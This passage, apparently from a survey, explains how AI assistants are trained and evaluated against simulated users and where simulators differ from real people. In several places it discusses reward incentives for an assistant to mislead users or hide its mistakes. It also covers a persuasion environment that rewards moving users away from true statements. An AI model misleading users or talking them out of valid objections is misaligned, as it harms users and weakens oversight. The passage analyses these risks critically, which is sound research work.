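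People do seem to stop editing before the text reaches their ideal. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, and write others without help. Editing moved the drafts toward the style each person used when writing alone, but the edited texts were still closer to the model's style. Participants nevertheless felt the edited texts represented them.

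The simulated user in Faltings and colleagues' work moves toward the same goal from any draft, but a real person's final text depends partly on the draft they were given. Training a model on texts edited by real people would therefore reinforce some of the model's own habits, as if the users had approved of them. This matters less for some texts than for others. Few people would mind if a bus report sounded like a model wrote it, as long as the costs were right.

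### Edits that add what the model could not know

Real edits can also add information that was missing from the model's input. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun et al., 2026) analysed 30,000 medical notes from a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to edit. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition with no support in the model's input, such as a recent laboratory result. The clinician could usually know such things, but the model could not.

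The officer's leases are an addition of the same kind, and training on many such additions teaches a model to invent plausible details. Faltings and colleagues deliberately train for this by rewarding the model for completing a text from a few words. Invented details do little harm when a user will correct each one, but they could be dangerous in a medical record that a tired clinician signs without noticing them.

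The real notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues used them only to classify the kinds of edits clinicians make. For training they again used a goal text, this time one written by a clinician. Three small open models drafted summaries of hospital stays from a public collection of patient records, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the clinician's summary for the same patient. GPT-5.5 chose what to change and how, but the content of its edits came from the clinician's summary. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable.

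Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the patient's records. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 find and undo the unsupported additions before training. Models trained on the filtered edits kept most of the improvement in content with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients. They found the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on all the edits in eight cases. The model trained on filtered edits did as well as or better than the untrained one in nine.

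The filter makes mistakes. Its labels for whether the records supported an edit matched clinicians' judgements on 78% of the 150 edits checked for one of the models. Some edits may also have looked unsupported only because the public collection lacked the relevant notes. Filtering works here because the records show what the model had in its input. But it also removes edits that could be useful for training. An addition like the leases could teach a model to ask how the town pays for its buses instead of guessing. Training a model to ask requires a simulated user who can answer, which a program that only edits words can't do.

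## Training assistants against role-played users

A simulated user has to understand questions to answer them, so developers usually use a role-played simulator. They train the assistant by reinforcement learning on the results of many thousands of conversations with the simulator.

### One round of training

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a plain version of this loop for everyday chatbot requests. Each round has four steps:

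1. The simulator receives an intent. The researchers had a language model summarise what the user wanted in each of nearly 270,000 real ChatGPT conversations.
2. The simulator writes a first message and the assistant responds. They continue until the simulator ends the conversation or the assistant has responded five times. The assistant never sees the intent.
3. Two LLM judges, which do see the intent, rate the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
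4. The assistant repeats the conversation five times for each intent. Training makes its responses in the higher-scoring conversations more likely and those in the lower-scoring ones less likely.

One training run used about 100,000 conversations and took three days on eight GPUs.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wrote the instructions on which this simulator's are based. Condensed and applied to the bus report, they would read roughly like this:

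> Act as a person using an AI assistant. You want a report comparing the monthly cost of leasing diesel and electric buses. Put little effort into your messages and leave out details at first. You can make typos, get facts wrong and overlook mistakes about things you don't know well. Say what you prefer. End the chat once you have what you want or the assistant can't help any more.

Before each message, the simulator also summarises the assistant's latest solution and notes what is still missing.

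In an example from Wu and colleagues, a simulated user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. An untrained Llama model writes one immediately, but its function also removes punctuation and common words such as "the", which the user didn't ask for. The user objects, but the model's final version is still wrong. The trained model first asks which word-splitting method to use and how to handle errors, and its final function passes every test.

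### The user as the environment

Let $z$ be the user's intent, $u_t$ the user's messages and $a_t$ the assistant's responses. When the assistant writes its response number $t$, it sees only the conversation so far,

$$o_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, u_t).$$

The assistant is a policy $\pi_\theta$ and the simulator is a policy $U$ that also knows the intent:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim U(\cdot \mid o_t, a_t, z).$$

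The assistant next sees $o_{t+1} = (o_t, a_t, u_{t+1})$, which consists of what it saw before, its response, and the user's next message. In reinforcement learning, the rule that determines which situation follows an action is the environment's *transition function*. The simulator is the transition function here, because it writes the user's next message, the only part of $o_{t+1}$ still unknown once the assistant has responded.

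To update the assistant, Suh and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each conversation's reward $R_i$ with those of the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_5)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \ldots, R_5)}.$$

If the five scores are 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7, the first conversation gets $-1.8$, the last two get $+0.9$ each, and the middle two have no effect. Every word the assistant wrote in a conversation gets that conversation's value.

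The simulator's range of behaviour is therefore important. Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing models behave almost deterministically, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. If, for example, real users answer each of an assistant's questions 60% of the time and otherwise ignore it, object or leave, only $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$ of them will answer all four questions in a conversation. An assistant trained with a simulator that always answers has learned that questions always get answers, and has had no practice with the other 87% of users.

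To add variety, Suh and colleagues also gave the simulator personas, including an impatient user who says "just guess", one who asks unrelated questions and one who types carelessly. All five conversations in a group used the same persona, because otherwise the assistant would have received credit for getting an easy user. The personas improved the trained assistant, though less than a simulator trained on real users' messages did.

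### A judge that knows what the user wanted

The judge compares the conversation with the intent, but a real user has to work out from the output whether it meets their needs. If the simulated user accepts an answer with a hidden mistake, a judge that has the right answer can still give it a low score. This reduces the incentive to mislead users that comes with training on their approval.

A judge that checks only the final figure gives the assistant little reason to make its mistakes easy to find. Suppose two bus reports contain the same wrong payback period, but only one shows the calculation. An officer reading them could correct that one and would probably miss the error in the other, but the judge would give both the same score.

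The judges in this loop have a summary of the user's intent but no correct answer, so they can miss factual errors. The summary also describes the entire original conversation, so the simulated user may start with wishes that the real user formed only after seeing the model's responses.

### Rewarding a response for what happens next

Standard RLHF scores one response at a time. A complete draft usually looks more helpful than a question, so a model trained this way has little reason to ask. CollabLLM scores a response by how the conversation could continue from it. (Galley and three others on the team had also worked with Faltings on simulated edits.)

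Wu and colleagues define the *multiturn-aware reward* of a response as

$$\text{MR}(a_t \mid o_t, z) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\,R^*(o_t, a_t, f \mid z)\,\right],$$

where $f$ is a possible continuation of the conversation and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation:

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + J.$$

$S$ measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. The middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write. For documents, $\lambda$ was 0.0001, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens lost 0.2 points. $J$ is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement.

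The researchers estimated the expectation by letting the assistant and simulator continue from each response three times, for at most two more exchanges, and averaging the scores. Computing it exactly would require simulating every possible continuation.

In the word-splitting example, an LLM judge that saw only the next response rated the premature function as more helpful than the questions. A test-based score gave both zero, since the function was wrong and the questions contained no code. With two exchanges of look-ahead, the questions scored much higher because they led to a correct function.

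The researchers created training data by having GPT-4o play the assistant and GPT-4o mini play the user. At each point in the conversation, they ranked several candidate responses by their multiturn-aware reward and continued from the best one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these conversations, and also trained the most developed version on its own responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

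The simulated tests covered article writing, programming and competition mathematics. The table compares that version with the original model and with the original model when instructed to ask questions.

| | Original | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article: similarity to the goal text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
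| Article: interactivity (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues summarise the results as 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% more interactivity than the best baselines. These gains are relative, so the rise from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics counts as a 32% improvement, although it is eight more problems out of 200. The interactivity scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because the judge gave top marks to assistants that asked all the relevant questions, and the training reward already included a judge's score for engagement. A high score confirms that the training worked as designed, but users may not want that many questions.

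The look-ahead itself seems to help. On articles, models trained with look-ahead did better than models trained with the same kinds of reward for only the immediate response.

The model trained on programming also asked for clarification more often on a new task, sometimes when it didn't need to. On questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

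### What happened when people used CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person chose a topic from a list, made notes about what they wanted to write, and wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. After at least eight exchanges, they rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

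The average rating for documents written with CollabLLM was 8.5. Of its users, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% for the original model, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%. They also spent 10.4% less time than people who used the original model and 15.6% less than those whose assistant was told to ask questions. One CollabLLM user said that it made them think of things they had never thought of. Another complained that it asked them to repeat information they had already given.

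This is much better evidence than the simulated tests, because real people chose what to write and random assignment made the groups comparable. The paper's headline figure, a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, equals the difference in percentage points between the two groups' shares of documents rated very good. With only about 60 to 70 people per group, a difference of that size is close to what chance alone could produce. Participants also rated their own documents, so the ratings don't establish that the writing was better.

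The study's rules also made people behave somewhat like the simulator. Participants had to reveal their notes gradually instead of pasting them in at the start, and the instructions encouraged them to answer the assistant's questions. The minimum of eight exchanges may also have favoured CollabLLM. If the original model wrote a good draft in its first response, the user still had to continue for at least seven more exchanges. Someone in a hurry might have preferred to paste in all the notes, get a draft and stop there.

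The study paid people $10 per conversation. At that rate, using people for the 100,000 conversations in one of Suh and colleagues' training runs would have cost a million dollars. Suh and colleagues used a similar writing task but a simpler reward and a smaller assistant, and found no clear benefit from training with a role-played user.

### Giving credit to single turns

If a conversation succeeds after ten exchanges, the final reward doesn't show which responses helped. CollabLLM deals with this by simulating several ways the conversation could continue after each response, which takes a lot of computation. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second model, the *critic*, to score each response directly.

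The main task was to write a Python function from an incomplete description. The simulated user could see a reference solution and answered the assistant's questions about it for up to ten rounds. Ten hidden tests then checked the function. The critic also saw the reference solution, but the assistant didn't, so the critic could immediately assess whether a question was likely to uncover the missing requirement.

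The critic learned from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. If $C(o_t, a_t, c)$ is its score for a response given the reference solution $c$, training minimised

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t C(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t C(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right),$$

where $+$ marks the better conversation, $-$ the worse one, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is low when the scores in the better conversation add up to more. Zhou and colleagues then had the assistant write 16 candidate responses at each point in the recordings and trained it to prefer those the critic ranked in the top half.

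The critic scores each new response without the user's next message, so this second stage needs no simulated user. The method still depends on simulation, because a role-played user produced the recordings.

Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 22.4% to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o's. Training on whole conversations with a version of DPO reached 34.4%. Without the reference solution as input to the critic, the success rate was only 31.2%, so most of the advantage came from that input. All the tests used simulated users.

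In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared simpler ways of assigning credit. They built eight environments with simulated users, including travel booking and a game in which the assistant guesses what the user is thinking of. In the game, only the correct guess earns a point. Rewarding each response with just the points it earned made training collapse, because most of the useful questions got zero.

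The best method gave every response in a conversation the same credit but scored the conversation higher if points came early:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward in exchange $j$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a correct guess in the third exchange would be worth 0.81, and one in the tenth only 0.39. The 8B model trained this way averaged 0.565 across the environments, compared with 0.508 when the points were simply added up. More elaborate formulas for dividing credit between responses brought no consistent improvement.

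By contrast, scoring single responses helped a lot in SWEET-RL, where the critic learned what made a question useful and could check it against the solution. UserRL's formulas used only the size and timing of the rewards, so they couldn't distinguish a clever question from an irrelevant one that happened to come just before a correct guess.

Qian and colleagues also tested their trained models with people in two of the environments. In the guessing game, the 8B model succeeded 56% of the time with a simulated user and 78% of the time with people. The simulator could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people treated the game as cooperative and gave extra hints. The models could use those hints, but the comparison doesn't separate their skill from the extra help.

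### What the simulated users take for granted

These methods make assumptions about the user that often don't hold when people correct models in real life. A more recent method, AutoInteract, tries to relax several of them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds AutoInteract's simulated users from the coding sessions in SWE-chat. Each simulated user has a profile that specifies traits such as how vague they are, how often they push back and how often they change requirements. The simulated conversation ends with a user message, and the assistant in training writes code in response. Executable tests, rather than an LLM judge, score that code.

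Training on these conversations raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter model on multi-turn competitive programming problems from 37.2% to 50.6%. On SWE-Together, a benchmark of software tasks that involve a user, its success rate rose from 34.9% to 38.5%.

| Assumption | Methods that relax it | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| The goal stays the same | AutoInteract adds changes of requirements | The final requirements must match a task with existing tests |
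| The user is patient | CollabLLM penalises long conversations, UserRL rewards early success, and Suh and colleagues add an impatient persona | SWEET-RL's user answers questions for up to ten rounds |
| Feedback is honest and prompt | CollabLLM's user may give wrong information by mistake | The simulators reply at once and have no reason to lie |
| The user is willing to explain | CollabLLM's and AutoInteract's users can be vague, and some of UserRL's answer only yes, no or maybe | The simulator usually knows the answer to a good question |
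| The user notices errors | CollabLLM's instructions let a user with little knowledge miss them | The simulator still sees the goal |

One of UserRL's environments also has a user who changes position, but only because the assistant's task is to persuade them. The assistant earns points for moving the user from strong agreement with a statement towards strong disagreement, whether or not the statement is true. Rewarding this skill is questionable in a model that should accept corrections, because the model could use it to talk users out of valid objections.

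Simulated users don't always behave as instructed. In one conversation published by Zhou and colleagues, the assistant has to write a function that decides whether a government should recognise a tribe. The reference solution requires an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25. The set-up was supposed to guarantee faithful answers, but the simulated user said four times that it wasn't sure of this number, even though it could see it. The assistant left the rule out of its final function.

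The assumption that users notice errors matters most for oversight. When CollabLLM's simulator comments on an article, it is given a complete version of what the user wants, so it has to ignore that version to miss a mistake as instructed. For web design tasks in SWEET-RL, the simulator compares the assistant's page with the finished one and describes the differences. An assistant trained this way gets feedback from simulated users that already have the intended result, whereas the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed to fix most of the hidden defects. Suh and colleagues' simulator is closer to a real user in this respect because it is given only a short summary of the intent, but the underlying model may still have more knowledge of the subject than the person it plays.

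## How simulated users differ from real ones

An assistant trained with simulated users will suit real users only to the extent that the two groups behave alike. The most direct way to compare them is to give both groups the same tasks and the same agent, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did with 451 people and 31 simulators in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

### The same tasks with people and with simulators

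The tasks came from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. Each of the 165 tasks has a database of bookings or orders, company rules that the agent must follow, and a written brief that only the customer sees. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A language model normally plays the customer, while the agent asks questions, looks up records and makes changes. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

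Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with people in the United States. Three separate groups worked through the tasks, producing three human conversations per task. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. Participants then answered a survey about whether the agent had succeeded and what the conversation had been like.

The *User-Sim Index* (USI) combines six measures of how closely a simulator matches these people:

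$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})}{6}.$$

$D_1$ covers communication style, such as politeness and message length. $D_2$ covers how much information the user gives and how early, $D_3$ covers questions and expressions of doubt, and $D_4$ covers reactions to errors. MAE is the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

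ECE, the expected calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeds. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|s_b - r_b|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at level $b$, and $s_b$ and $r_b$ are the agent's success rates there with the simulator and with people. An ECE of 0.12 means that the two rates differ by 12 percentage points on average.

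Each $D$ is an average of Dice scores. If a behaviour has the rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, its score is

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is $100 \times 30.6 / 64.3 \approx 48$. A simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of turns would get the same score, because the score doesn't depend on the direction of the difference.

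| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Survey answers | Agent's success | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

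DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, but still far below the 92.7 that groups of people scored when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The index mostly compares averages. If every simulated customer behaved like the average person, the simulator could score well even though real customers vary a lot.

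### Giving information and reacting to mistakes

In the air purifier task, the agent asked for the customer's name and postcode. One participant answered "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all the tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. An agent trained with GPT-4o as the simulated user will therefore rarely have to interpret very short replies.

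Simulators erred in different directions. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, a learned simulator, did so in only 3.0% and sounded certain ten times as often as people did.

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users used less accusatory language than people, and that GPT-4o, playing the user, changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. They illustrate this with an airline task. When the agent opened the wrong booking, the human participant refused to confirm any changes and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. Given the same brief, GPT-4o named a booking that turned out to be for a different route. It apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had named.

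The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker than the rest because the researchers searched all the user's messages for words such as "useless" and "instead", without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. "I'd like the red one instead" could count as a change of approach even if the agent had made no mistake. DeepSeek's high score of 87.6 therefore doesn't show that it objects to the same errors as people do.

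Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the differences by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. They then ran it on 50 of the tasks.

| | People | Usual instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
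| Turns that show emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, but it showed less emotion even though it was told to express frustration. Its ECE also rose from 0.18 to 0.29. These results suggest that correcting one behaviour can easily make another worse, though they come from one set of instructions for one model, and others might work better.

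### Why agents succeed more often with simulators

The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an "easy mode". It succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators than with people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the simulators' trouble following a complicated brief rather than to realism.

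However, some of the gap may come from the experiment's design. The participants were also playing a role, and a participant who forgets part of the instructions can make the agent fail the final check. Real customers may explain their wishes badly, but they don't have to remember them from a page of instructions.

A similar experiment supports this explanation. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-4o play customers in τ-bench's shopping tasks and examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The customer caused 62.2% of the failures when people played the role and 40.0% when GPT-4o did, while the agent caused 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. Some of the human mistakes were probably misunderstandings that real customers would also have, but the study doesn't separate these from poor role-play.

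Simulated customers break their briefs as well. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found such violations in nearly a quarter of the successful conversations on τ-bench-style tasks.

To reduce poor role-play, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 screen the human conversations and discarded those that failed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screening may also have removed some of the confused or uncooperative behaviour that simulators lack, which would make the measured gap too small.

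The success rates also depend on a grading program that participants often disagreed with. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. The program is sometimes wrong, since auditors have found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. But participants can also be wrong, because they may not notice that the agent ordered the wrong item.

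Also, not every simulator creates the easy mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ECE was 0.081, the same as between groups of people, although its USI was among the lowest. A simulator can thus give an agent a realistic success rate while behaving quite unlike a person.

### How simulators rate the agent

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the survey about the same conversations that people had rated. On a scale of "no", "partially" and "yes", GPT-5.1's average answer to whether the agent seemed human-like was more than one step closer to "yes" than people's. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings were slightly lower than people's only on whether the task had succeeded.

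Some of the disagreement could be because GPT-5.1 had only read the conversations, while the participants had been in them. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI agent and then rated their satisfaction and frustration turn by turn. An LLM judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own (about 0.17 for both feelings, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order). Human readers did no better, at 0.16 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration. The judge and the human readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.58 and 0.49.

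So how a user feels is hard to infer from a transcript, even for another person. But this doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 usually rated the experience too high.

If a judge scored every conversation one point too high, training would not change, because GRPO, the algorithm in Suh and colleagues' training loop, subtracts the average score of a group of conversations. But if a judge favors cheerful phrasing more than people do, training will make the assistant more cheerful.

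### Differences between groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table covers only participants aged 18 to 34, the one age group available in every country. Calibration error is the gap between people and simulators, in percentage points.

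| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The difference between the American dialect groups was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. The dialect difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

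A developer who tests an agent with only one simulated customer gets one overall success rate, which can't show whether the agent works less well for some groups. Seshadri and colleagues tried giving the simulator a typical name and home city for each country, but this did not reliably help. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 points for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

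They also conclude that simulators make the hardest tasks look too hard. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs. Chance would produce some of this difference. A task the agent really completes 30% of the time has a 17% chance of five failures in a row ($0.7^5$), so some of the tasks chosen for their 0% success rate were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. But there were just three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

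The choice of simulator can affect results as much as the choice of participants. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Everyday chats, code and writing

Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of role-play, because the people in them had their own goals. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, used about 1,000 such conversations from public collections, on 16 subjects ranging from job applications to mental health. They summarised the user's task in each conversation, gave the summary to a simulator, and had the simulator talk to GPT-4o-mini. Their framework, *realsim*, compares real and simulated users on eight dimensions, including intent, feedback, emotions, knowledge and personal details.

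The table shows some of the results. The last column measures how much simulated and real users differed in how often they praised, complained, asked for another attempt or gave no feedback. A value of 0 would mean the simulator did each of these as often as people.

| User | Turns per conversation | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | – |
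| UserLM-8B | 7.4 | 90 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with a tailored persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 27.3 |

The role-playing models wrote at least twice as much as people and gave much more positive feedback. They also revealed more about their supposed relationships, past and plans. Tailored personas, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, made this worse for all three role-playing models. UserLM-8B was closest to people on most measures, but its training data included one of the collections the real conversations came from.

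Some differences appeared only in particular subjects. For job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or revise something, while GPT-4o-mini often asked how to improve an application. If an assistant were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the user, its training would include more examples of giving advice than of writing covering letters.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators on programming and writing. Their method looks at the whole range of behaviour instead of the average. An LLM first described how the user behaved in each conversation, for example how they made requests and responded to answers. A program then sorted similar descriptions into 500 clusters. If $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster $c$, and $M(c)$ is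 the average of the two, the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The measure is 0 when the two groups behave in the same ways equally often. To check the clusters, the researchers showed people three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, and people picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

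Two groups of real users were 0.028 apart on programming and 0.020 apart on writing, while the closest simulators were 0.246 and 0.411 away from real users. The closest on programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed to reproduce terse messages and commands, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely showed. But it reproduced some kinds of pushback well, including rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors, so simulators are evidently not too agreeable in every setting.

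In both studies, the simulators talked to newer assistants than the real users did, a weakness the τ-bench experiments avoid. One of the main sources of real conversations was WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, while the simulators talked to GPT-4o-mini in one study and Qwen3.5-122B in the other. If the newer assistants gave better answers, some of the simulators' extra praise may have been deserved.

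A simulator that resembles people in one setting may not do so in another. This study and that of Zhou and colleagues include several of the same models. Lower distances in the table and higher USI scores are better.

| Simulator | Distance on programming | Distance on writing | USI in customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 | 46.9 |
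| gpt-oss-120b | 0.343 | 0.537 | 67.8 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 | 64.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest to real users of 24 simulators on programming but ranked 27th of 31 in customer service. HumanLM-opinion, a specialised simulator, almost tied with it on programming and came last in customer service. These rankings come from two studies that measured different things, which may explain part of the contrast. The tasks also differ. A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow a detailed brief, which small specialised models do poorly. A developer would therefore need to test a simulator on the kind of task it will be used for.

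Using several simulators adds little variety because many of them behave alike. Mehri and colleagues found that randomly alternating between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only reduced the distance on programming from 0.246 to 0.226.

### Ranking assistants with an unrealistic user

An unrealistic simulator can still be useful for comparing assistants if it ranks them correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for this use. In the study, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants to get help with a maths problem or write a document, and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and an LLM rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

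With simple instructions, the simulated and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents, where 1 means the same order. Adding a detailed profile of each user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The profile described what the person knew or preferred, how long their messages were, how they gave feedback, and many other habits. Simulating users this way cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation.

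The profiles came from the same human conversations the simulator was supposed to reproduce, so a developer has to collect those conversations first. The correlations are for averages over groups of conversations, such as all those with one assistant at one level of difficulty, and individual ratings varied a lot. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases. In document writing, people rated all but two weak assistants about equally, so much of the correlation for that task may come from recognising the weak ones.

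Simulated users can be easier to work with than real ones and still allow a fair comparison between assistants. If a simulator raises every assistant's score by ten points, their order stays the same, but favouring one assistant can change it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that deliberately making simulated users give one agent more favourable feedback changed the agents' scores and ranks, yet three existing sets of tests for simulators failed to detect the bias.

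Simulated users can also change when the assistant does. *The Illusion of Intervention* argues that changing the condition being tested can also change the simulated users' hidden traits, so the two conditions are no longer tested on the same population. For example, the users simulated for a blunt assistant might be more patient than those simulated for a polite one. This weakens one of the main arguments for simulation, that it makes tests repeatable.

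A simulator that ranks existing assistants well may still be unsafe to train with. The nine assistants in SimulatorArena had not trained with its simulator. Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that scores highly in the simulated conversations, even if people would dislike it and none of the nine assistants showed it.

### Which assumptions about users hold

Between them, the methods for training with role-played users assume that the user is patient, gives honest and prompt feedback, explains willingly, keeps the same goal, and notices errors.

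Simulated users can be more patient than real ones. In *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi and colleagues sent some human shoppers to a deliberately bad agent, which misread keywords and dwelt on irrelevant trivia. These shoppers' average frustration score was 0.16, compared with 0.06 for those who got the helpful agent, and their satisfaction was 0.23, compared with 0.38. A role-played simulator was told to quit if it became too annoyed, but it stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad agent, according to Meshi and Goldman's summary of the paper.

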